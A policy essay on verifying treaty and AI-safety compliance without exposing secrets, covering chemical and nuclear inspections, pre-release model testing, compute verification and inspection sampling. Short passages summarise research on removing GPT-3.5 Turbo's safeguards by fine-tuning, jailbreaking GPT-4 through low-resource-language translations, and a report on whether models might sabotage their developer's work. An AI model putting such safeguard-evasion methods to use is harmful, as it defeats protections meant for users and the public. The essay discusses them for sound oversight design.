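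### Managed access at chemical and nuclear sites

Inspectors use managed access where secret but legal activity might be near something banned. Whatever the party hides, the inspectors must still be able to find out whether anything banned is there.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists measures that a site may take to protect secrets during a challenge inspection. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, reproduces the rules. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. In exceptional cases, they may admit only one inspector to part of the site.

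The site may also ask inspectors to visit a set number of buildings instead of all of them. The inspectors choose which ones, so the staff cannot know in advance what to clean up. Suppose banned chemicals are hidden in two of a base's 40 buildings. Inspectors who choose 10 buildings at random have a 44 percent chance of picking at least one of the two, and with 20 the chance rises to 76 percent. Because the number of buildings affects the chance of detection, negotiators should calculate that chance before agreeing to a number.

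Yes-or-no analysis protects commercial recipes well. The OPCW's portable instruments can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and show the operator only the matches. But an inspector finds only what is in the library. The convention's schedules did not include the Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, until 2020. Before then, a test limited to listed chemicals could easily have missed them.

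Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), contains the nuclear version of managed access. A state may ask for managed access for safety reasons, to protect commercial secrets, or to withhold information that could help others make weapons. The arrangements must still let the IAEA obtain "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

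In practice this often means agreeing on a route through the site. An IAEA guide for national authorities also describes a site where security staff escorted the inspectors, helped them take the pictures they needed without capturing sensitive objects, and then reviewed the results with them. The IAEA may take the original image file to Vienna or leave it at the site under an IAEA seal, while the operator keeps a copy.

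Inspections of centrifuge plants have worked in a similar way since the 1980s. Six countries with enrichment technology negotiated an approach with the IAEA and Euratom that lets inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, several times a year. The inspectors follow agreed routes and look for changes in the pipework that would allow higher enrichment, which they can do without seeing inside a centrifuge.

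#### Who builds the instrument?

Between 1996 and 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on a way to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the design of the part inside. A detector would measure the radiation, and a barrier of shielding and electronics would reduce the result to a green or red light. The three never put the system into use.

The hardest problem was trust in the device. The owner of the plutonium feared that an outside detector might record secrets, and the inspectors feared that the owner's detector might always show green. One remedy is for the owner to supply several identical detectors. The inspectors choose one at random to use, which never leaves the site, and take others away to dismantle. Any device meant to monitor AI chips raises the same problem.

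#### After the inspection

Inspectors bring back papers and samples that also need protection. The OPCW (2019) confidentiality policy classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected, according to the damage a leak could do. A state's annual declaration might be restricted, an inspection report protected, and a site plan or sample highly protected. Staff see only what their job requires and must keep secrets even after their employment ends. Some documents never leave the plant and are locked up there between inspections. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

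These rules depend on the people who apply them. The CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and, according to research Coe and Vaynman draw on, reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The chemical convention reduces this danger by barring nationals of the accusing and accused states from a challenge inspection team, though an intelligence service can still recruit citizens of other countries.

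Private chemical companies have accepted thousands of routine inspections under the OPCW's confidentiality rules, so the rules seem strict enough to protect commercial secrets. There is much less evidence about military sites where the host expects the inspectors to find something.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

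The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site. It must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing and let them in within 108. A state given 12 hours' notice can therefore wait five days after learning the location before it admits anyone. For up to the first 24 hours, it doesn't have to record what leaves, and inspectors may never search staff members' private cars. But nerve agents leave traces that are hard to remove in five days, and the inspectors can take air and soil samples around the edge while they wait.

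As of 2021, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the convention's early years but never requested an inspection there. No state requested one in Syria either, although several governments openly disbelieved Syria's declaration.

Several explanations are plausible. The accuser has to describe its concern and the information behind it, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim they cleared it, even if it moved the evidence. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. States have also had gentler options. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully managed a range of shortfalls through measures including informal clarification and technical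 assistance.

An inspection power can deter violations even if it is never used, though that effect can't be measured. The longer it goes unused, the less it deters, because using it becomes a bigger diplomatic event. A designer can prevent this by making such inspections ordinary. For example, the verifier could carry out two short-notice inspections a year at parties drawn by lot, so that a visit would not imply an accusation. The verifier could also have the power to start an inspection itself, so that no government would have to accuse another.

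### Access to unreleased AI models

AI already has a rough form of managed access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test some models before release under voluntary agreements. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In this kind of arrangement, testers send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers, so they never hold its weights.

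Companies have since given government testers more access, including to versions of models with some safeguards removed. These versions help because a tester who sees only the finished product can't easily tell whether a model is unable to explain how to make a pathogen or is refusing to.

Sometimes both sides have secrets. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. The agency could not hand over classified designs, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. So the agency supplied a list of warning signs it could safely share, and the two tested the filter on invented conversations.

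When access is voluntary, the company decides which models outsiders test, how long they have and sometimes what they may publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI shared sensitive information about the model on the condition that its legal and communications staff approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition. Readers can learn from such a report, but they cannot know how the same review would have changed a less favourable one.

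#### Redactions

California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers remove material from the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but developers decide what to remove, and the law doesn't require any state office to routinely compare the published and full versions.

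The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. The public would have seen a redacted safety plan, while the attorney general could have asked for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice likewise give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, and publish summaries where these are needed to deal with the risks.

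An outside reviewer can check a report's redactions without making the redacted text public. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted text and published its own review. A law could require such a reviewer to state, for each redaction, whether seeing the missing passage would change a reader's conclusion about compliance.

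Illinois will require independent audits, which suit secretive companies because auditors can read internal documents and interview staff without publishing what they learn. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead choose the auditor from an approved list and bill the company.

### Proving facts about computing without revealing the model

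None of these arrangements would satisfy rival governments that suspect each other of secret training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat finding undeclared runs and checking declared ones as separate tasks. For the declared ones, researchers have proposed re-running small pieces of the work:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It sends the verifier a hash of each copy, and of the code and data used. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hashes, but the developer cannot later substitute another model without changing them.
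2. After training, the verifier picks some intervals at random.
3. The developer loads the saved copies for those intervals into a small computing cluster that both sides have inspected and that has no outside connection.
4. The cluster repeats the training for each interval and reports only whether the result matches the next saved copy.

If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the intervals and the verifier re-runs 60 of them without ever seeing the weights, the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one false interval (1 − 0.95^60).

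This method has serious difficulties. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the comparison must allow for small differences, and a developer might hide cheating within them. A developer might also design code or data to pass the test while concealing what the run was for. Finally, someone must build a cluster that both the United States and China believe is free of hidden devices, which is the same problem as with the plutonium detector, but on a larger scale.

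In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a related method for testing a finished model. Some Nvidia chips can seal off part of their memory so that only approved code runs there. A developer could load its model's weights and a government could load its secret test questions, and each would see the score but not the other's material. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government.

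They also suggest a cruder but possibly more practical method. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. An inspector could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between them. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. The inspector would have to check the cables and equipment but would not need to check any code.

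| Method | What it can keep secret | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Everything the chips compute | Usable now, if the party opens the building |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Weights and code, if the questions are narrow | Usable now, though nobody knows how many violations they would catch |
| Questioning a model on the company's computers | Weights | In use, mostly by voluntary agreement |
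| Restricting connections between groups of chips | Weights, code and data | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
| Running agreed tests in a chip's sealed memory | Weights and test questions | Early versions exist, but a government might break them |
| Re-running samples of training in a shared cluster | Weights, code and data | Research |
| Devices that check the data passing between chips | Weights, code and data | Research |
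| Activity records made by the chips themselves | Weights, code and data | Research, and may require replacing insecure chips |

Baker and colleagues are optimistic about verification in the long run. They outline six largely independent layers and find a plausible answer to every obstacle they identify. But they expect that parties could still get around the layers that rely on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement that began next month would therefore depend on people visiting buildings, counting hardware and talking to staff.

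#### What a narrow answer can still reveal

Better technology does not always make agreement easier. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about small satellites and AI, which can help a state both check an agreement and gain a military advantage. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) applies the point to AI computing. Even if each report contains only a yes or a no, a series of reports may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival can combine the reports with data on power use and job advertisements, or store them until a better AI system can extract more information.

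Fear of this can start a cycle in which a party restricts its data, doubts about its compliance grow, and the other side demands still more access. Daley proposes testing how much information each monitoring method leaks when used repeatedly, and giving the inspected party a record of what the verifier collected and kept. It would also help if every party reported once a quarter, on the same day and in the same format, so that no one could infer the timing of a party's work from the timing of its reports.

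However, no test can determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither side derived its number from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

### When a secrecy claim hides a violation

The obvious objection to these protections is that a party breaking the standard will use them to hide it, by calling the evidence a trade secret or a matter of national security. The verifier cannot test that claim without seeing the secret.

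In early 2012 the IAEA asked to visit a building at Iran's Parchin military base where it suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and satellite images then showed demolition and earthmoving around the building. When Iran agreed to sampling in September 2015, its staff wiped the surfaces while the IAEA watched by camera. The laboratory found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to support a conclusion. The IAEA reported that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. The three years of delay did far more damage than the use of Iranian staff to take samples, which may have been an acceptable way to protect a military base.

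The two treaties address the objection by imposing a duty on a state that claims secrecy. Under the chemical convention, a state that gives inspectors less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the concern by other means, such as lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use its right to protect national security to conceal a violation. The Additional Protocol also accepts other means at several kinds of location and requires the state to try them "without delay".

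This is the right principle, but "every reasonable effort" has no threshold and "without delay" has no number. A standard for AI developers could be more exact:

> A party that withholds evidence to protect a secret states, within five working days, what kind of secret it is and which question the evidence would have answered. Within 30 days, it offers another way to answer that question that is at least as likely to detect a violation. The verifier decides whether the offer is good enough. Until the verifier has an answer to the question, the party keeps the relevant places, equipment and records unchanged, and the verifier lists the question as open.

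A developer that refuses to show its training code could offer to re-run 60 intervals in a sealed cluster, once such clusters exist. Until then, it might let an auditor read the code on its premises, without a phone or notebook, and report only a yes or no. The duty to preserve evidence would have mattered most at Parchin, because demolishing the building would then have been a breach, whatever it had contained.

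A party may sometimes have no way to prove that it meets the standard without revealing a secret. For example, a government might run a classified military model on the same chips as a civilian one and be unable to show anything about either without exposing both. The verifier should then leave the question open because it still lacks the evidence, even if the government has an honest reason for withholding it. The verifier can also ask the government to move the civilian work to a separate building before the next inspection, so that showing evidence about one model no longer exposes the other.

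## Checking parties that cannot yet report reliably

Some parties cannot answer a verifier's questions even if they want to, because nobody has collected the facts or the one official who knew them has left. Managed access does not help these parties because, unlike a government hiding a military model, they do not have the information to disclose. The verifier has to help them produce evidence and then decide how far to rely on it.

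### National Authorities without laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention offers the best data on this problem because every member must adopt the same minimum set of laws, called the "initial measures". The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts the members that have adopted them.

| States that report | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covering all initial measures | 107 | 130 |
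| Laws covering some | 35 | 36 |
| No laws, or nothing at all | 47 | 27 |

All 193 members except Somalia have a National Authority. At least 26 states therefore have an office that is supposed to collect information from chemical companies but no reported law requiring the companies to provide it.

The position was much worse in October 2003, when the members adopted an action plan to fix it. About 60 percent of states had told the OPCW what measures they had taken, compared with 95 percent now, and about a third had laws covering the key areas, compared with 67 percent now. The comparison is rough because the OPCW changed its criteria in 2013. Since then, the number of states with these laws has risen by just under two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 states would not all have them until about 2058.

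Progress was no faster in the latest year. Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the total rose by only two. One of the two was Samoa, whose updated report the OPCW credits to closer contact with Pacific states. Part of the gain may therefore reflect better reporting of existing laws rather than new ones.

In March 2025 the OPCW asked every member for an update. Of the 27 states with no reported laws, 18 (67 percent) did not reply, compared with 39 of the other 166 (23.5 percent). Some of that difference is circular, since a state that never writes to the OPCW stays in the first group by default. The difference is also not evidence about chemical weapons. Most of these states probably did not reply for the same reason they have no law, which is that few people there work on the subject.

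### Why a report can get worse

Some states sent the OPCW a less complete account of their laws in 2025 than before. States rarely repeal bans on nerve gas, so it is more likely that a new official filled in the form without the predecessor's files. The OPCW attributes the discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping, and OPCW (2024) described the same problem. When OPCW staff queried the reports, some states corrected them.

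States also told the OPCW that they had too few staff, high turnover and too little technical expertise. Several had no overview of their own laws on chemical weapons, because ministries did not tell the National Authority when they passed something relevant.

Old reports cause the opposite error. If a state doesn't reply, the OPCW generally leaves its previous status unchanged. The Comoros last sent an update in 2011, and Kiribati and Niue in 2010, yet all three still count among the 130 states with complete laws. Their laws may well be complete, but nobody has confirmed this for well over a decade. A verifier could print the date beside each answer and relabel the answer "unconfirmed" after five years.

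Even complete laws go out of date. The convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals grew in June 2020 to include the Novichok agents. Five years later, 82 states had put the change into effect and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had not done so or had not said whether they had. Only 63 states lack complete laws, so at least 36 of those 99 have them.

Some states' laws refer to the convention's list and can change with it, while others copy the list and need an amendment whenever it changes. A country writing an AI law faces the same choice with computing thresholds. If it has a small legal staff, it should probably refer to the shared standard, although its parliament then gives up some control over the text.

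### Late declarations

Declaring on time takes different skills from passing laws. Kenya, which has no reported legislation, filed its annual chemical declaration for 2024 three days before the deadline, while Belgium, which has complete laws, filed one day late. Denmark was 16 days late but had warned the OPCW in advance, the only state to do so that year. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) also lists Ireland and Singapore among the late filers, so lateness alone is a poor sign of low capacity.

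An early count overstates the share of states that file on time because it leaves out the slowest ones. By the end of May 2025, 83 states had declared their activities for 2024, and 69 of them (83 percent) had submitted at least part of their declaration by the March deadline. By March 2026, 90 states had declared, which lowered the on-time share to 77 percent. Kuwait filed its 2024 declaration the day before the 2025 one was due.

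For 2025, 66 states with something to declare met the deadline, according to the OPCW, and six more reported that they had nothing to declare. Such "nil" declarations are voluntary. For 2024, 92 members filed neither kind, and the OPCW could not tell from the missing forms alone which had no relevant industry and which had forgotten to check. Its staff therefore wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024, and asked whether the activities had stopped. This check is sensible and takes little effort, but it cannot find a plant that the state has never declared. A compulsory one-line nil declaration would at least require someone in each state to check whether it had anything to declare.

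### What outside help has achieved

Of the 27 states without reported laws, 25 have a draft, so writing the text is not the main obstacle for most of them. The OPCW says some governments have more urgent business, some lose momentum after an election, and only a few lack the expertise to write a bill. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned their old drafts and plan to start again.

| Help from the OPCW | What happened in the year to July 2025 | What is known of its effect |
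|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Staff commented on texts from six states | Improves a bill but does not get it through parliament |
| Online form that stores earlier answers | States used it for 40 percent of updates, up from 38 | Staff spot contradictions more easily |
| Mentoring between states | India worked with Kenya, Malaysia with Sri Lanka, and the United States with Guatemala | The OPCW expects progress but gives no results yet |
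| Visits for decision-makers | Three members of parliament from the Marshall Islands came to The Hague | The delegation promised to pursue its bill |
| Reminders | 136 states sent updates, compared with 53 in 2014 | More replies, but only a slow rise in complete laws |

Walsh and colleagues, who work for non-profits that provide this kind of help, recommend model laws, methods for finding gaps and support tailored to each state. Model laws are useful for a country starting from nothing, but the visit by members of parliament looks more promising for a country whose bill has waited eight years, because the visit reaches the people who can schedule a vote.

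The IAEA's COMPASS programme is more intensive. It starts with a joint assessment by the agency and the state, which the IAEA says covers six areas. The two then agree on a package that may include training, software, equipment or legal help. Seven states took part in the pilot from 2020 to 2023: Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. The IAEA says the help led to new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven. It quotes a Malaysian official who called the programme a "game changer" that had helped the country find gaps, revise its rules and improve training within two years.

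The IAEA reports that the four states in the next round had received 20 activities by June 2025, including two reviews of regulations and a mock inspection. The agency also runs an online portal that 127 states had joined. The portal logs past exchanges, so a new official can see what their predecessor sent.

None of this establishes that COMPASS makes reports more accurate. States apply to join, so they are probably more motivated than average, and a new regulation is only a step towards a correct report. When the programme has more applicants than places, the IAEA could test it by drawing lots to decide which states to help first. If 12 states applied for six places, it could help six now and six in two years, and meanwhile compare how many errors inspectors found in each group's reports. With 12 states, this comparison could detect only a large effect, but it would be better evidence than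 testimonials.

The programme has reached 11 states in five years, and it relies on donations of money and staff. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* describes a similar reliance within the agency, whose regular budget pays for inspections while new capabilities depend heavily on outside support. Donors can withdraw that kind of support. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. That funding was not for legal assistance, but a standard that requires parties to build capacity should not rely on voluntary donations to make this possible.

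### How far to trust a self-assessment

Nearly all the figures on chemical weapons laws come from states' own reports. The OPCW can check many of these reports because 159 states have sent it the text of at least some of their measures. But 166 states report having laws, so at least seven have sent no text, and the OPCW cannot tell from the text alone whether a state enforces its laws.

Public health has tested self-reports more directly. The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, require states to be able to detect, report and contain dangerous outbreaks, and to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) every year how well they can do so. States first had until 2012 to develop these abilities. By November 2014, 64 states had said they met the requirements, 81 had asked for more time and 48 had said nothing. Ebola was then spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.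 A WHO review committee recommended adding outside evaluation to the self-reports.

Joint External Evaluations began in 2016. A country first scores itself from 1 to 5 on about 50 indicators, such as whether its laboratories can test for priority diseases. Foreign experts then visit for about a week, examine the evidence and agree on final scores with their hosts. Countries must submit the yearly self-report, but the evaluation is voluntary.

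*Is Countries' Transparency Associated with Gaps Between Countries' Self and External Evaluations for IHR Core Capacity?* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) found that countries generally rated themselves higher than outside experts did, and that the gap was related to a country's transparency, as indicated by its civil liberties score. This is a reason to check some self-reports more closely than others, but the gap does not measure dishonesty. The yearly form long relied on yes-or-no questions, so a country with one working laboratory could truthfully answer yes and still deserve a 2 out of 5. A country's two scores could also come from different years, and countries that invite evaluators may differ from those that don't.

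A verifier with outside scores for a random sample of parties can use them to correct the overall average, but should be careful about correcting the score of any party outside the sample. In an invented example, evaluators visit 20 of 100 parties, chosen at random. The 20 gave themselves 70 points on average and the evaluators gave them 58, so the self-reported average for all 100 is probably about 12 points too high. But if the gaps for individual parties ranged from 0 to 30 points, an unvisited party that reports 70 could deserve anything from 40 to 70.

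Evaluators can be wrong as well. Haider and colleagues (2020) found that countries' Joint External Evaluation scores did not correlate with how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Deaths also depend on a population's age and on how well a country counts them, so this doesn't make the scores worthless, but it suggests measuring how an authority performs as well as its capacity.

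One such measure, 7-1-7, gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one more day to notify the health authorities and another seven to complete the first response. Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied it to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials detected 54 percent of the events in time and met all three targets in 27 percent. These figures also show which step failed, unlike a general score for "surveillance".

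A weapons verifier could set a similar task. Suppose one state has reported exporting a ton of thiodiglycol, the mustard gas ingredient, to another. The verifier gives the importing state's National Authority ten working days to name the company that received it. The exporter has already told the verifier the answer. If the authority finds the company, it has shown that it can get information from its own industry. Otherwise, the verifier can see where the authority needs help. The task takes a few hours of staff time and is hard to pass by exaggerating.

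### Small AI developers

A start-up with twelve employees may have nobody who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Free tools, such as the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, lower the cost of testing. But an unskilled tester can miss dangerous abilities and honestly report finding none. Small developers therefore need access to skilled testers more than they need reporting forms.

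The European Union's AI Act offers some help through regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Small companies can generally take part for free, and can later use their sandbox documents as evidence that they comply.

Many small developers build on a larger company's model and can reuse much of its evidence. If Meta has tested an open model for help with biological weapons, a firm that adapts it to answer questions about tax law doesn't need to repeat all of that testing. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines take this approach. A company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and those duties cover only the modification.

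But a small modification can undo a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that training on ordinary, harmless data could weaken safeguards by accident. Both cases fall far below the one-third threshold. A better rule would let the small developer rely on the larger company's tests of what the model can do, but require it to rerun a short test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. The larger company could supply that test with the model.

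### States without an evaluation institute

Most governments have no body that can test an advanced AI model. When ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, Kenya was the only one from Africa. A government outside such a group can read the developer's report or another government's conclusions, but it can't easily tell whether they apply in its own country.

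Language is one reason a party may be unable to report reliably. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated 520 harmful English requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. At least one translation got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79 percent of the requests, while the English originals succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. GPT-4 is an old model and developers have since worked on the problem, but a Zulu-speaking health worker could have learned very little about how the model behaved in Zulu from a report of tests run in English.

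The network's members later divided such work in a joint test covering ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. This pattern suits governments with few specialists. A large institute can test for dangerous abilities once for everyone, while a small local team checks translations and looks for failures in the country's clinics and schools. The local team contributes evidence that the large institute lacks.

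States can also pool their staff. Euratom runs a common system of nuclear accounting for the whole European Union, so Malta does not have to build a complete one of its own. A dozen African or Pacific states could share an AI testing team in the same way. They would have to agree on who appoints its head, and the team would need the right to publish findings that embarrass one of those states.

A state with no AI developer may still host a foreign company's data centre and so hold evidence that other parties need. Its officials may never have counted chips or inspected a network. The state should address this when the company applies for a building permit, before the chips arrive. It can make the permit conditional on the company giving the verifier access and paying for it.

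### Who should pay for the proof?

When a party cannot produce evidence, another party can easily pay for the tests, records and staff needed. But the first party should usually not receive a favourable finding until the evidence exists, because getting one sooner gives it a reason to remain unable to report.

The Chemical Weapons Convention normally requires a state that owns chemical weapons to pay for their destruction and for verification. When Syria said in 2013 that it could not afford this, other governments paid. Syria still had to declare everything, and the OPCW kept the questions about its declaration open.

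Charging the party for its own reporting makes sense because it knows most about its activities, often profits from them, and has a reason to find the cheapest way to document them. The case for a common fund is that everyone benefits when a weak party can report, and that a fund costs less than sending inspectors to investigate every time a party fails to report.

The choice between these arguments should depend mainly on whether the party chose the activity that creates the need for proof. Training a model with 10^26 operations, at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 per hour. A $1 million programme of outside tests would add less than 1 percent, so a developer that can afford the training run can afford the tests, however few people it employs. The island with 50 kg of hospital shielding has no nuclear industry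 to charge, and a complete set of national reporting rules could cost more than the shielding is worth. The common fund should pay for its report, or for an inspector to visit and weigh the shielding.

A party may exaggerate its weakness to get free help. Offering practical help instead of an exemption reduces this problem. A party that is short of staff has good reason to welcome someone who will do the count, unless it has something to hide and wants to keep that person out. Refusal does not prove that a party is hiding something, because a government may also distrust foreign experts. An unanswered letter is not a refusal either. Eighteen of the 27 states without reported chemical weapons laws did not answer the OPCW, so the verifier should telephone, and if necessary send someone, before drawing any conclusion.

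The people who help a party write its report should not also check it, because they would be judging their own work. They should train the party's staff as they go. If a consultant completes the form and leaves, the next official who has to fill it in will have no records to work from.

A clause on help could read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

A party that cannot supply the required evidence says what it lacks before the deadline. Within 60 days, the verifier offers practical help. The common fund pays for this help unless the party earns more than a set amount from the activity concerned. The helpers take no part in checking the result. Until the evidence exists, the verifier records the requirement as "not yet shown". After two years, an outside evaluator sets the party a practical task, and the party's performance determines what help continues.

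## Dividing inspections among unequal parties

Site visits, interviews and practical tasks all take inspectors' time, and no verifier has enough to check everything. Checking the same proportion of every party's sites gives the verifier much better assurance about some parties than about others, even though it seems an obvious way to divide that time fairly.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose a party has N sites, d of them break the rule, and inspectors visit n sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one offending site is:

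> 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. The fraction is therefore the share of possible samples that miss every offending site.

A large party has 100 sites, 5 of which break the rule. Inspectors who visit 20 of them have about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one violation. A small party has 20 sites, one of which breaks the rule, and inspectors who visit 4 have a 20 percent chance of finding it. Both parties break the rule at 5 percent of their sites, and inspectors visit 20 percent of each party's sites, but the large party is more than three times as likely to be caught.

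The IAEA's older inspection criteria used three detection probabilities: 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) and 90 percent (high). To reach them, inspectors would need to make this many visits:

| Chance of finding a violation | Large party (5 violations at 100 sites) | Small party (1 violation at 20 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 percent | 5 | 4 |
| At least 50 percent | 13 | 10 |
| At least 90 percent | 37 | 18 |

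To be 90 percent sure about the small party, inspectors have to visit nearly all of it.

The difference comes from the number of violations. If the large party also had only one offending site, 20 visits would give a 20 percent chance of finding it, the same as for the small party. The designer must therefore decide how large a violation the inspectors need to be able to find. If the danger is a single nerve gas workshop, one violation matters as much in a large country as in a small one, so a country with five times as many sites needs five times as many visits. If the concern is widespread carelessness, such as badly kept records, a modest sample is enough for a party of any size. When 5 percent of sites are at fault, 20 visits have roughly a two in three chance of finding at least one of them, whether the party has 100 sites or 1,000.

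The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they visit and that the inspected party cannot predict the sample and clean up in time. If inspectors overlook half of the violations they visit, the small party's 20 percent falls to 10.

### How the OPCW chooses chemical plants

At the end of 2024, 80 states had 5,072 industrial facilities that were large enough for routine inspection, according to OPCW (2025). The organisation inspected 200 of them that year, while before the pandemic it inspected 241 a year. Most of the facilities make no chemical on the convention's three schedules. They produce ordinary organic chemicals in large amounts, but some have equipment that could also make a weapon.

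| Kind of facility | Subject to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39 percent |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18 percent |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3 percent |
| Other chemical production | 4,441 | 137 | 3 percent |

The rates broadly follow how dangerous the chemicals are. At 3 percent a year, a plant has about a one in four chance of at least one visit in ten years (1 − 0.97^10). At 18 percent, the chance is about 86 percent. These figures are rough because the OPCW lowers the odds for some sites it has already inspected.

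The OPCW uses a weighted random draw to choose which plants in the last two categories to inspect. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the weights reflect a fair geographical spread and what the OPCW knows about each site. For plants in the last category, member states can also make proposals. No site receives more than two of these inspections a year. The state gets at least five days' notice, and inspectors stay no longer than 24 hours unless both sides agree to an extension.

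The annex also limits the number of these inspections a state can receive in a year to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites in the two categories, or 20, whichever is lower. For a state with 4 sites, the formula gives 3 + 0.2, so inspectors can make three visits. For a state with 1,000 sites, it gives 3 + 50, so the limit of 20 applies.

The table shows what these ceilings allow inspectors to find if they use every visit and never go to the same site twice.

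| Declared sites | Most visits in a year | Chance of finding a single offending site | Chance of finding a violation if 5 percent of sites offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 75 percent | Not applicable |
| 20 | 4 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 100 | 8 | 8 percent | 35 percent |
| 340 | 20 | 6 percent | 65 percent |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 percent | 65 percent |

A state reaches the limit of 20 inspections at 340 sites and can then build more plants without receiving more inspections. The scheme is about 37 times as likely to find a single secret producer in the state with 4 sites as in the state with 1,000. But it is much more likely to find widespread violations in the large state than in a state with 20 sites.

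Whether this division makes sense depends on who is likely to cheat. If the danger is a dishonest plant manager, and every plant is equally likely to have one, a visit is as likely to catch cheating at one plant as at another. The verifier would then gain little by returning to the same four plants every year. If the danger is a government that picks one of its plants for secret work, a government with 1,000 plants has far more places to hide it, so the ceiling is least helpful for the states with the most plants. Challenge inspections do not count towards the ceiling and could fill this gap, but no state requested one in 2024 either.

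Money seems to limit the OPCW's inspections more than the treaty does. In 2024 it made 147 inspections in the two categories, fewer than two per state on average. The treaty would have allowed at least 240, because each of the 80 states has a ceiling of at least three. States with very large industries may still reach their ceilings.

The 2024 inspections mostly improved declarations. Inspectors recorded no uncertainties about compliance, but 11 visits raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 visits inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Inspectors also visited three plants that did not qualify for inspection, because the state's declaration contained errors. Plants that states have not declared cannot be selected in the draw.

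### The IAEA's State-level approach

In nuclear safeguards, the party that might cheat is the state, so the IAEA increasingly plans its inspections for each state as a whole. Its older criteria applied to each facility separately. They called for the ability to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, the same materials in used fuel within three months, and less sensitive material within a year. Two states with identical reactors received much the same inspections, even if only one had a plant that could extract plutonium from the used fuel.

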